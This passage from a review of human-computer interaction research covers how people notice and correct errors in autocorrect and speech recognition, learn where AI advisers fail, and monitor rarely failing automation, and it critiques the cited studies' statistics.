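With five people in each group, these results are only suggestive. The tests on frustration and effort also treat each person's seven ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Participants also experienced few failures. If the reported frequencies are shares of the words typed, someone in the 10% group had one or two wrong replacements, and someone in the 20% group had four or five. One person who noticed a wrong replacement took it as a sign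 of being a bad typist, as some users of speech recognisers blamed themselves for errors.

People may keep autocorrect on even if they distrust it. *Effects of Personality Type on Trust in Autocorrect and Preferences* (Kneifel, Spaeth and Stuerzlinger, 2022) reports that 18 of 22 participants had it switched on, and seven of those 18 said they did not trust it. Informal follow-up suggested that some did not know it was optional or could not find the setting. Most participants in the *Auto-Cucumber* study also needed help to turn it off. Kneifel and colleagues also suggest that autocorrect may act too rarely to motivate people to change the setting.

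A fifth of Kneifel and colleagues' participants typed slowly and deliberately, so autocorrect rarely had anything to replace. Most of them had switched it off at some point. *The Limits of Expert Text Entry Speed on Mobile Keyboards with Autocorrect* (Banovic, Sethapakdi and colleagues, 2019) reports that people's dislike of typing errors limits their speed, which makes highly accurate autocorrect less useful. This is a mild form of underreliance, since people spend time avoiding mistakes that the software would have fixed.

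### Detecting a noticed error from brain signals

If a phone could detect that its user had just noticed a wrong replacement, it could immediately offer another word. In *Automatic Classification of Auto-correction Errors in Predictive Text Entry Based on EEG*, Putze, Schünemann and colleagues (2017) looked for signs that users had noticed such errors in electrical activity recorded from the scalp. When people see a result that conflicts with what they expected, the recording typically shows a characteristic pattern, called an error potential, within about half a second.

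Twelve people typed 120 sentences each on a tablet that swapped 5% of their letters for neighbouring ones. At that rate, about 23% of five-letter words contain at least one wrong letter. To make autocorrect's replacements noticeable, the researchers had the tablet vibrate, play a sound and show the new word over the keys where participants were likely to be looking. They also told participants to watch the corrections closely and asked them not to use Backspace.

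A program then classified each replacement as right or wrong. Since 74% of the replacements were right, a program that always answered "right" would have been 74% accurate. Stuerzlinger gives the results for each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "right" | 74% |
| Brain signals alone | 69% |
| Typing context alone | 81% |
| Brain signals and context | 85% |

The context included the length of the word, the number of equally close words in the dictionary, the typing speed and any pause after the replacement. Brain signals added four percentage points to the result from context alone. The word's length and the number of close alternatives help predict autocorrect's mistakes whether or not the user has noticed anything, so the 85% does not measure how well the program detected whether users had noticed a mistake.

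The combined program found 65% of the wrong replacements, and 82% of its alarms were correct. In 100 replacements with 26 errors, it would catch about 17 and raise about four false alarms. This might save some effort for people who have noticed an error, but it would help less with errors that phone users leave in their text because they never saw them, since an unseen error causes no surprise for the electrodes to record. Mehdizadeh, Cutrell and colleagues (2023) later added eye tracking to such recordings in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Error-Related Responses During Predictive Text Interactions*.

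### Listening for dictation errors

People who dictate to a device without a screen have to catch its errors by ear. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), 48 sighted people each dictated 40 sentences to Google's speech recogniser and heard each result read aloud once. After each one, they judged whether it contained an error and, if so, tried to locate it.

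The researchers compared four kinds of playback. Two of them used the recogniser's confidence score, its estimate of how likely its result is to be correct. When the score was low, one slowed the voice down and the other played a warning beep before the voice.

| Playback | Correct judgements | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 s |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 s |
| Slow only when uncertain | 85% | 4.9 s |
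| Beep when uncertain | 79% | 5.4 s |

Slowing only the uncertain results was significantly better than slowing everything. Its five-point lead over normal speed was not significant, so it may not help.

Participants knew what the slow speech meant, so it was also a hint. In a pilot, the threshold flagged 85% of the results that contained errors and 25% of those that did not. If it worked as well in the main study, someone who reported an error whenever the voice slowed down, without listening to the words, would have been right 75% to 85% of the time. The beep gave the same hint without raising accuracy, so the slower speech may have made errors easier to hear. However, the difference between the beep and the slower speech was not significant either. Marks that show a language model's uncertainty raise the same question of whether people examine the flagged text or just follow the flag.

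Locating the errors was harder than judging whether there were any. Across all four kinds of playback, participants located 49% of the errors. They found 62% of missing words and 49% of substituted words, but only 2% of words the recogniser added. Yet 86% to 94% of participants, depending on the kind of playback, agreed that errors were easy to identify.

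## Speech recognition and the choice of another input method

People who dictate to a screen can see each wrong word, and they know what they said. They can often correct an error by repeating the word, spelling it aloud, writing it with a pen or typing it. Some of these methods work much better than others, so researchers can use dictation to study whether people find the better ones.

### Ways to correct a dictated word

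For *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces*, Suhm, Myers and Waibel (2001) recruited 15 students and office staff, most of whom had never used speech recognition. Participants first practised the correction methods for 45 to 60 minutes. They then read aloud newspaper sentences of about 19 words each. The recogniser got 75% of the words right, so a typical sentence had about five errors. Participants tapped each wrong word on a touch screen and corrected it. They were told to fix every error as quickly as possible.

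Each participant worked under four conditions. One offered a keyboard and mouse, and another offered respeaking (saying the words again). The other two let participants choose between respeaking, spelling aloud and handwriting, and one of these also highlighted words recognised with low confidence. All four conditions provided a list of alternative words. The highlighting did not speed up correction.

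The table gives the success rate of each method and an estimate of the time it took.

| Method | Success per attempt | Time per attempt | Time per corrected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from the list | 24% | 5.6 s | – |
| Respeaking | 35% | 8.7 s | 25 s |
| Handwriting | 75% | 7.8 s | 10 s |
| Spelling aloud | 82% | 7.8 s | 9 s |
| Typing | 87% | 6.1 s | 7 s |

The times come from the researchers' model of input speed. One attempt takes

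T = overhead + R × input time,

where the overhead covers choosing a method and getting started, and R allows for the recogniser's delay. Saying a word took 1.3 seconds, R was 2.6 for respeaking and the overhead was 5.4 seconds, which makes 8.7 seconds. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, the user needs 1/a attempts on average, so a corrected word takes T/a seconds. Speech is the quickest way to enter a word, but respeaking was the slowest way to correct one because it failed so often.

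In the model, every attempt is equally likely to succeed, although accuracy fell when people repeated a word by the same method. The model also handles one word at a time, whereas participants respoke about 3.5 words at a time and so spread the overhead across them. The measured speeds still show a similar pattern. Participants needed about 22 seconds per word in the respeaking condition, 12.5 with speech and pen, and 9 with keyboard and mouse. When the researchers fitted the model to nine participants and tested it on the other six, its predictions were within 18% of the measured speeds.

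In the model, if recognition is instant and every method has an overhead of three seconds, respeaking must succeed about 64% of the time to match spelling at 80% accuracy. The article gives a figure of about 60%. The article also predicts that perfect respeaking would correct 24 words per minute under these assumptions, but the formula gives only 14.

### How choices changed with experience

When participants could use speech or pen, they tended to respeak at first, but later they more often began with spelling or handwriting. One participant moved towards handwriting and another towards spelling, each choosing the method that was most accurate for them. Participants said they would still prefer respeaking if it were as accurate as the other methods.

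Suhm and colleagues conclude that users initially prefer speech and learn to avoid ineffective methods. This is probably right, but their statistics support it less clearly than the conclusion suggests. They divided each person's choices into blocks of 40 corrections, or about 20 minutes. One test found no effect of time, but it could not have found one, because the methods' shares add up to 100% in every block and so their average never changes. An earlier version of the study, *Model-based and Empirical Evaluation of Multimodal Interactive Error Correction* (Suhm, Myers and Waibel, 1999), reports that the link between a method's accuracy and its use grew significantly with experience. The 2001 article did not confirm this growth, but it did find a significant increase in spelling and handwriting as first attempts.

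Learning was also far from complete. Across the experiment, respeaking made up 28% of corrections, compared with 35% for handwriting and 14% for spelling. By the estimates above, respeaking a word took about 15 seconds longer than spelling it. The worst letter in the pen experiments added little more than that over a whole session. The dictation users therefore had far more to gain from switching, yet many were still respeaking after an hour.

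The setting was close to ideal for learning. The wrong word stayed on the screen, and the speaker knew which word belonged there. Speakers made about 40 corrections in 20 minutes, could see whether each one worked, and could switch to another method in one step. Someone who checks dictation by ear has only one of these advantages, which is knowing what they said. The study cannot show whether people would have switched from respeaking to typing, because no condition offered both.

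### Repeating a word after it has failed

People do not always switch after a failure, even when they have a reliable alternative. Larson and Mowatt (2003), in *Speech Error Correction*, summarise research by Karat, Halverson and colleagues on the commercial dictation programs of 1999. Users respoke the text in 40% of corrections, and this worked 47% of the time. They went on to a third attempt half of the time and to a fourth a quarter of the time. Efficient users learned to stop after two attempts and try something else. Beginners took 7.3 steps to correct an error, and experienced users took 3.5.

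In their own experiment, Larson and Mowatt, who worked at Microsoft, let six people correct dictation on a prototype of its tablet software. Participants could respeak, choose from a list of alternatives or tap an on-screen keyboard. The recogniser substituted a wrong word 490 times. Respeaking was the first attempt in 256 cases and succeeded in 67% of them. After the 84 failures, participants did the following:

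| Second attempt | Times chosen | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Respeaking again | 50 | 50% |
| Choosing from the list | 18 | 33% |
| On-screen keyboard | 16 | 100% |

Most people repeated the method that had just failed, although the keyboard worked every time. This may have been reasonable, because tapping letters one by one is slow and a second try at speaking had an even chance of success. In a separate experiment with twelve people, Larson and Mowatt found that correcting a 90-word paragraph took 314 seconds with the on-screen keyboard and 411 with respeaking, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Participants rated respeaking slightly higher for how much they liked it.

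Participants abandoned the list much more readily. It failed on the first attempt 115 times, and in 111 of those cases they respoke the word next. Users have no reason to recheck a list that lacks the right word, whereas respeaking the word may produce a different result. The software also let people respeak without closing the list or reselecting the word.

How easy a method is to reach affects how often people use it. In the 1999 programs, users chose from the list in only 8% of corrections. Opening it took an extra step, and it was often empty if they had tried other methods first. On the tablet, users tried the list at some point in 47% of corrections, even though it contained the right word less than half the time. Microsoft had also improved the list's suggestions, and the two studies involved different people and tasks, so the increase cannot be attributed to easier access alone.

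Some methods may not occur to people. According to Larson and Mowatt, participants in a 1996 experiment by Oviatt and VanGent spontaneously tried to spell a word aloud in only one of 1,680 correction attempts. In the dictation study by Suhm and colleagues, spelling was the most accurate method without a keyboard, but people used it least, even after a tutorial.

People can also switch input methods before an error happens. Oviatt writes in *Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface* (2000) that people who can both speak and write to a computer are more likely to write a foreign surname than other words. Routing around errors this way works because people can guess which names the recogniser will get wrong. Switching after an error helps because speech and handwriting recognisers tend to confuse different words, so the other may get right a word that the first got wrong.

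### Speaking more clearly to a machine

Users who keep speaking may still change how they speak. One such change is hyperarticulation, the slow, emphatic speech that people use with a listener who has trouble understanding them. In *Predicting hyperarticulate speech during human-computer error resolution* (1998), Oviatt, MacEachern and Levow compared what people said to a simulated recogniser immediately before and after an error, at a low and a high error rate. At both rates, speakers drew out their words and paused more often and for longer after an error. At the high rate, they also pronounced sounds more distinctly and stumbled less.

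Exaggerated speech often helps a human listener, but it could cause more errors in recognisers of that time. Suhm and colleagues explain that developers trained these recognisers only on normally pronounced speech, so exaggerated speech matched the training data less well. Oviatt adds that the changes in speech start and stop abruptly and may affect only part of an utterance, which made them harder for recognisers to handle. Users who exaggerated their speech to correct one error could therefore make another more likely.

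Repeating a word also worked badly for reasons other than hyperarticulation. A word that was misrecognised once is likely to be difficult for the recogniser, and it is still difficult when repeated. Corrections also contain many short words, which are harder to recognise, and often lack the surrounding sentence. When Suhm and colleagues made the recogniser take account of the preceding words, the accuracy of respeaking rose from 43% to 53%. They used the same recordings, so the speakers' pronunciation cannot explain that part of the problem.

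People still adjust their speech for machines. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment by Cohn, Barreda and colleagues in which adults and children gave instructions to a voice assistant and a human. Adults lengthened their utterances more for the assistant, and children raised their pitch more. After a staged recognition failure, speakers raised their pitch further, most clearly the children.

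Whether such speech still harms recognition is less certain. *Phonological complexity, speech style, and individual differences influence ASR performance for Tarifit* tested an Arabic recogniser on Tarifit, a Berber language of Morocco. The software recognised clear speech more accurately than casual speech and got fewer words completely wrong. The benefit depended on the sounds, and long consonants at the start of a word remained difficult. *I Know You're Listening* (2025) found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, made fewer errors on the target words when synthetic speech was slowed down. But Whisper's errors followed a different pattern from those of people listening in a second language, so speech that sounds clearer to a person may not help the software in the same way.

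These results count against a general rule that careful speech confuses recognisers. However, deliberately clear speech is not the same as the speech of someone who is getting annoyed after being misrecognised. *Linguistic disparities in cross-language automatic speech recognition transfer from Arabic to Tashlhiyt*, a related study of another Berber language, notes that its recordings were not of people talking to a device. A direct test would run recordings from before and after an error through a current recogniser, but no such test seems to exist for the recognisers of 2025 and 2026.

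Current speech recognisers still make enough errors to matter when users choose an input method. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), Whisper had an error rate of 14% on spontaneous speech when the test left out hesitations such as "um", and 9% when it included them. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a system that asks the speaker to repeat only the doubtful part of a sentence. The speaker doesn't have to find the error, but some of the published examples fail because the system also misrecognises the reply.

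Changing one's speech to correct an error can be harmful as well as ineffective. *Voice-Assisted Technology for People With Parkinson's Disease Experiencing Speech and Voice Difficulties* considers smart speakers as a tool for speech practice. A patient cannot tell whether an error came from their speech or from the device, and may practise a bad habit because the device happened to respond to it. The authors therefore want therapists to teach patients how to interpret the errors.

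### When correction gets harder

Two small studies varied the number of recognition errors and gave people only one way to correct them. In *The Effects of Errors in Speech Transcription*, Bao, Ahmed and Stuerzlinger (2022) asked twelve people to dictate 29 phrases each. For one group, the software injected errors 33% of the time by showing Google's second-best guess instead of its best. Participants could respeak part of the phrase once and then had to move on, so they could not adapt by switching methods.

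The injected errors made no statistically significant difference. Participants entered 116 words per minute with a 30% error rate when errors were injected, compared with 120 words per minute and a 24% error rate without them. Average frustration rose from 1.3 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale, a borderline significant increase. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a substantial effect.

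The comparison was also weaker than "33% against 0%" suggests, because the group without injected errors still had many real ones, which the researchers attribute partly to unnatural phrases. An injected "error" could even have corrected a real one if Google's second-best guess was right when its best guess was wrong. One participant in the group without injected errors called the system "very dumb", while one in the group with injected errors thought it more accurate than other systems. These users evidently based their judgments on more than the error rate the researchers had set.

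Murad, Munteanu and Stuerzlinger (2019), in *Effects of WER on ASR Correction Interfaces for Mobile Text Entry*, found that errors affected the work of correction. Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Ten graduate students dictated three short messages twice each, then saw output the researchers had prepared using recordings in American and Scottish accents. They corrected it by choosing from up to eight options for each word.

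| Message | Word error rate | Average correction time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% / 44% | 21 s / 91 s |
| 2 | 31% / 36% | 34 s / 24 s |
| 3 | 20% / 52% | 28 s / 53 s |

Participants corrected the second message faster when it had more errors, possibly because of practice. The paper lists a single order for the six tasks. If everyone followed it, the version that took 91 seconds came first and the version of the second message with more errors came last. The third message is the best evidence that errors slow people down, because participants corrected the version with more errors after the other version and still took almost twice as long.

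Participants had other difficulties besides the number of errors. They swiped quickly through runs of correct words, but scattered errors and long columns of options slowed them down. Many felt overwhelmed by the options, and by the time they had taken them in, they had often forgotten the sentence they had dictated.

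## Errors that follow a rule and errors that look random

People who dictate can rarely tell in advance what the software will get wrong, apart from names and other unusual words. Two systems with the same error rate can differ in how predictable their errors are. Suppose two machines inspect parts on an assembly line, and each misjudges one part in ten. One misjudges every red part and no others, while the other misjudges parts at random. A user of the first machine can inspect the red parts by hand and trust the machine on the rest, but a user of the second has no reason to doubt one judgment more than another.

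### An inspection game with a hidden rule

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn such patterns. They hired people online to play a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI adviser judged whether each was defective. The player could accept the AI's verdict or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting a verdict made money on average only if it had less than a 20% chance of being wrong.

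Players could not learn to spot defects themselves, because the researchers generated the rule for defects at random. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. After each choice, they saw the result and their earnings.

For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. The player then lost several times on small blue circles before overriding Marvin on them too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, the player treated all small circles alike. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45. A player can also make the rule too broad. For example, a player who overrides Marvin on all small objects gives up 4 cents for every small square that Marvin judges correctly.

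On average, players' earnings moved closer to the best possible as the game went on. This may overstate how well people learn, because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to filter out spam, and some of them may have been honest players who never found the rule. Players also had little incentive to correct a rule that was too broad. Computing paid nothing whether or not Marvin was right, so players couldn't tell from the payoff alone that they could have trusted him.

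### What makes a rule easy to learn

Bansal and colleagues varied three properties. Two belong to the error boundary itself.

Parsimony is the simplicity of the rule behind the errors. "Red and square" is a simple rule, and "red and square, or small and circular" is a more complex one. Players earned more when the errors followed a simple rule.

Stochasticity is how much the rule fails to separate errors from successes. When the rule separates them perfectly, Marvin is wrong about every object that fits the rule and right about all others. The researchers compared this with three versions in which the rule predicted errors less reliably. The last column of the table is calculated from the payoffs.

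| Errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on other objects | Players making the right choice | Average gain from accepting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | rose towards 100% | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | rose towards 100% | 4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | rose towards 100% | 4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | stayed near 50% | 1 cent |

In the last version, the best policy is still to override Marvin on objects that fit the rule and accept the rest. But a player who does this loses 16 cents on about one in seven accepted objects, so a good decision often looks like a mistake. Players may not have found the rule, or they may have found it and decided that an average gain of one cent was not worth the losses.

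Bansal and colleagues also report that looser rules made it harder for players to trust Marvin. At the 70% setting, fewer than half of players trusted Marvin in rounds where it was right. If the objects in those rounds fitted the rule, this distrust was sensible, because accepting such objects loses 10 cents on average.

The third property is the task's dimensionality, the number of features that describe each object. Players generally earned less when there were more features. With three two-valued features, there are 12 possible rules of the form "red and square". With five there are 40, and with ten there are 180.

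For a given number of features, players earned more when the rule had more conditions, such as "small red circles" instead of "small circles", which seems to contradict the finding about simplicity. Bansal and colleagues explain that the added conditions made the errors more specific. But if all kinds of objects were equally common, each added condition would also halve the number of objects Marvin got wrong, and players would earn more because Marvin was more accurate. The same problem could affect the comparison of simple and complex rules, since "red and square" would cover a quarter of all objects and the two-part rule would cover half. These comparisons support the researchers' conclusion that equally accurate systems can lead to different team performance only if the researchers adjusted the mix of objects to keep Marvin's accuracy constant.

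Errors that follow a rule can look random to a user. The AI may use information that the user cannot see, so two cases that look identical to the user are different for the AI. Arif's injected errors, by contrast, were random. They occurred only on particular letters in the pen experiments and across all the keys on the faulty keyboard.

### What knowing the rule is worth

The payoffs in the game can also be used to compare two advisers with the same accuracy. Let p be the share of verdicts that are wrong. If all the errors fall on objects with a visible feature, a player who knows this overrides the adviser on those objects and accepts the rest, earning

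4 × (1 − p) cents per object.

If the errors are random, the player can only treat all objects alike. Accepting every verdict earns 4 × (1 − p) − 16 × p = 4 − 20p cents per object, and overriding every verdict earns nothing. The table shows the most a player can earn per object with each adviser.

| Accuracy | Errors follow a visible rule | Errors are random |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.96 cents | 3.80 cents |
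| 95% | 3.80 cents | 3.00 cents |
| 90% | 3.60 cents | 2.00 cents |
| 80% | 3.20 cents | 0 cents |
| 70% | 2.80 cents | 0 cents |

An adviser that is wrong 20% of the time in a predictable way is worth more than one that is wrong 5% of the time at random. The random adviser has to be over 96% accurate to be the better choice. This supports Bansal and colleagues' recommendation that developers sometimes accept a slightly less accurate system if its errors are easier to learn. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that current AI can be very good on average but still hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable.

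At 99% accuracy, the rule is worth only 0.16 cents per object, and few people would bother to look for it. The rule matters much more if a wrong verdict costs 16 dollars instead of 16 cents. Accepting everything from the random adviser then loses about 12 cents per object, so the player should override every verdict, and the adviser is worth nothing despite being right 99% of the time. The predictable adviser is still worth 3.96 cents per object to a player who knows the rule.

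These figures are upper limits because they apply to a player who already knows the rule, can see the relevant feature and gets the right answer whenever they override the adviser. A player who is still learning the rule, or whose own judgment is sometimes wrong, earns less.

### When an update moves the errors

A user who has learned where a system fails can lose that advantage when the system changes. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion study by the same researchers, found that an update can improve an AI's accuracy but worsen the team's performance.

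For example, suppose that in the inspection game Marvin is 80% accurate and fails only on small circles, which make up 20% of the objects. A player who knows this earns 3.2 cents per object. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 90%, with correct verdicts on small circles but errors on large red squares, which make up 10% of the objects. A player who keeps to the old rule still overrides Marvin on small circles, for no gain, and accepts the wrong verdicts on large red squares. Per 100 objects, the player gains 4 cents on each of 70 and loses 16 cents on each of 10, which averages to a gain of 1.2 cents per object. The player's earnings fall by more than half, although Marvin makes half as many errors. Learning the new rule would raise them to 3.6 cents per object.

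If the update had instead fixed half of the small circles and introduced no new errors, the player would have kept earning 3.2 cents without learning anything. The researchers call such an update backward compatible. They measure compatibility as the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right. This is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, in the first example and 100% in the second. Developers can train a new version to avoid new errors on inputs that users have learned to trust, though this may reduce its accuracy somewhat.

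People can adjust to a change if they see its consequences. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed data from an experiment in which AI advice on chess became worse partway through. Performance dropped sharply, then partly recovered within ten trials of the change. Like many studies of automation monitoring, the experiment changed how reliable the advice was, whereas an incompatible update also changes which cases the AI gets wrong.

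### A toolbar that guesses what you need

An older experiment on adaptive menus found less benefit from predictability. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) asked 23 people to find and click buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. An extra toolbar showed copies of eight buttons that the user might need next. If the right button was missing, the user could still find it in its usual menu.

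The toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. The predictable version showed the eight most recently used buttons, while the contents of the other changed at random. Every participant tried all four combinations, with 60 buttons to find in each. The table gives averages, with ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | 50% accurate | 70% accurate | Random | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
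| Time to finish | 197 s | 177 s | 186 s | 188 s |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 71% | 86% | 79% | 78% |
| "I knew when the extra toolbar would have what I needed" | 2.60 | 3.44 | 2.30 | 3.74 |
| Feeling in control | 3.80 | 4.66 | 3.73 | 4.73 |

Greater accuracy made people faster and more willing to use the toolbar. Predictability made them feel more in control but had no significant effect on speed or use. In Bansal and colleagues' game, by contrast, players earned more when the errors followed a cleaner rule.

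The difference in stakes probably explains much of this. A wrong guess by the toolbar wasted a glance, and people saw at once that the button was missing. Eye-tracking recordings from some participants suggest that the predictable toolbar saved glances. People looked there in vain for 34% of the buttons, compared with 41% for the random one. Over 60 buttons, this saves about four glances. If each takes half a second, that is two seconds out of three minutes, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. In the inspection game, by contrast, each avoidable error cancelled the earnings from four correct verdicts.

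The predictable toolbar was also harder to predict than its simple rule suggests. Most participants could describe the rule afterwards, but to use it they had to remember which eight buttons they had clicked last. Knowing why a system fails is of little use to people who cannot apply the rule quickly enough. Even with this version, participants rated the statement that they knew when the toolbar would help only 3.74 out of 7 on average.

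Participants were very good at judging the overall error rate, estimating the two accuracy levels at 50% and 69% on average. They looked at the toolbar first for 79% of buttons when it was more accurate and 66% when it was less accurate. Many also assumed that the random version was trying to guess what they needed.

### Practice at finding an AI's mistakes

If people are slow to learn where a system fails, training might help. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice with the words that most influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They did this for two batches of ten reviews, and the AI judged eight in each batch correctly.

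Between the batches, three of the four groups practised "debugging" the AI on eight other reviews. They judged whether its advice was right, corrected the highlighting where it seemed misleading, and then learned what they had missed. The fourth group answered the same eight reviews without feedback.

The researchers expected the training to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, but it did neither. The table shows the averages for the three trained groups.

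| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Someone who always followed the AI would have been right on 80% of the reviews. The participants therefore relied on it too little from the start, and if anything the training made this worse. They thought the AI was right on fewer than 60% of the reviews.

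He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early gave people a bad impression of it. Switching fell most in the group that saw the AI's worst examples first, from 43% to 29%. But the order of the examples had no statistically significant effect, and neither did the training itself when the researchers compared the changes in all four groups. Tiredness may explain some of the decline, since the sessions took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30.

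The eight training reviews also made the AI look less accurate than it was in the main task. It was wrong on half of them, to balance its strengths and weaknesses, but on only a fifth of the main-task reviews. Anyone who took the examples as typical would have had good reason to trust it less. More importantly, its errors did not follow a simple rule that people could learn from eight examples. Participants could learn that the AI made mistakes and that its highlighting could mislead, but this would not help them much to decide which advice to reject. Players in the inspection game had many more rounds and could name the features that mattered.

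The experiment is therefore weak evidence against training that teaches people an actual error boundary, but it does show that a general warning, even a vivid one with practice, can lead to underreliance.

### Learning from experience with recent AI

Researchers have seldom given people a fair chance to learn where an AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks and never told participants the right answers. Only ten studies gave such feedback, and none tested its effect by giving it to only some participants.

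The re-analysis compared the performance of people and AI together with that of the better of the two alone. The combination did worse, by about 0.31 standard deviations, when participants saw explanations of the AI's output but never learned the right answers. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by about 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain. The studies differed in many other ways, so feedback may not have caused the difference. Berger and colleagues also followed participants from task to task in the three studies that had suitable data. People learned to side with the AI where it was better, but only when the task offered informative cues. This fits the results of the inspection game.

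In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether people received feedback. People discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that had argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to tell the two apart.

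Each question had only two possible answers, so a chatbot that was always wrong was as useful as one that was always right to a user who noticed the pattern and chose the other answer. The pattern was very simple, but people found it only when they received feedback, and not always then. They had only four conversations to learn it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations about images, gave participants no feedback and found no overall learning during the experiment.

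Both experiments concern whether an AI deserves trust overall. Few recent studies ask whether people can learn which inputs it gets wrong. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no significant difference in people's use of the AI after errors on easy tasks and after errors on hard ones, and called for experiments that vary how easily people can learn the pattern of errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published that July, describes little earlier research comparing patterns of AI errors. So the best evidence that people can learn where an AI fails comes from a 2019 game with coloured shapes, in which every mistake immediately cost the player money.

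## Monitoring automation that rarely fails

Players in the inspection game saw the result of every decision. Someone who watches an autopilot or approves an AI system's output has much less to learn from, because the machine is nearly always right and a missed failure may go undiscovered. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for poor monitoring of such a machine. The word "complacency" came from aviation, where investigators used it for crews who stopped keeping watch because they wrongly assumed all was well.

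### Four gauges and two other jobs

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the two best-known experiments on complacency, in which a total of 40 people used a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

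Participants manually kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer drifted away from the centre. Usually the software detected the drift, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed the drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see the drift and press a key. After that the gauge reset itself, so a participant who missed a failure never found out.

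For half of the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and the software stopped working altogether in the last two blocks.

People whose software varied in reliability caught roughly four in five of its failures, while those whose software had constant reliability caught about a third. The difference was significant in every block except the first. When the software stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up. Both groups had been about equally good at watching the gauges by hand before the experiment.

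Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a view of a device when they first use it, and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. If the device's reliability varies, the view doesn't become fixed.

This experiment suggests that people missed failures because the failure rate was constant. It is often cited as evidence that people miss failures because they are rare, but the software failed often, two to seven times every ten minutes. The constant and varying groups also had the same number of failures on average. Within the constant group, people whose software failed seven times per block did not do significantly better than people whose software failed twice, although with 24 people divided among four schedules, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

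The silent reset may have helped keep the constant group's view of the software from changing. On the 56% schedule, someone who noticed a third of the failures would see nine automatic corrections and about 2.3 failures per block, so they would estimate the software's reliability at about 80%.

In the second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task. People caught nearly all the failures, whether reliability was constant or varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people had missed them earlier because they were attending to something else.

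### A single failure

Later researchers made failures much rarer. In a 1996 study by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once in a session, either early or late. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late, and if they had other tasks to do.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring was much worse at realistic levels of reliability. It was also worse when the displays took more thought to interpret, and it declined further as people gained experience with the system. This decline matters because supervisors at work have far more experience with a system than laboratory participants do.

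Participants trusted the automation more as its reliability rose. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that seems to describe the same two studies, adds that people who reported more trust monitored less well. Trust may have made them careless, or they may have trusted the automation more because they missed its failures.

Single-failure studies are realistic but yield little data. Each participant either catches the failure or misses it, so 30 participants provide 30 yes-or-no results. If half catch it, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

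Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, used more frequent failures. Their 96 participants watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants detected failures about equally well at all three levels, and less well when they were busier. They overlooked failures about 2.5 times as often when the automation gave no alert for a real problem as when it raised a false alarm. A false alarm draws attention to the display, whereas a missing alert looks the same as normal operation.

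These studies suggest that the error rate has little effect on monitoring while failures are fairly common, but that monitoring gets worse once they become very rare. It is unclear where the change begins, because the tasks differ and no single experiment here covers the whole range of error rates.

### Rare targets in visual search

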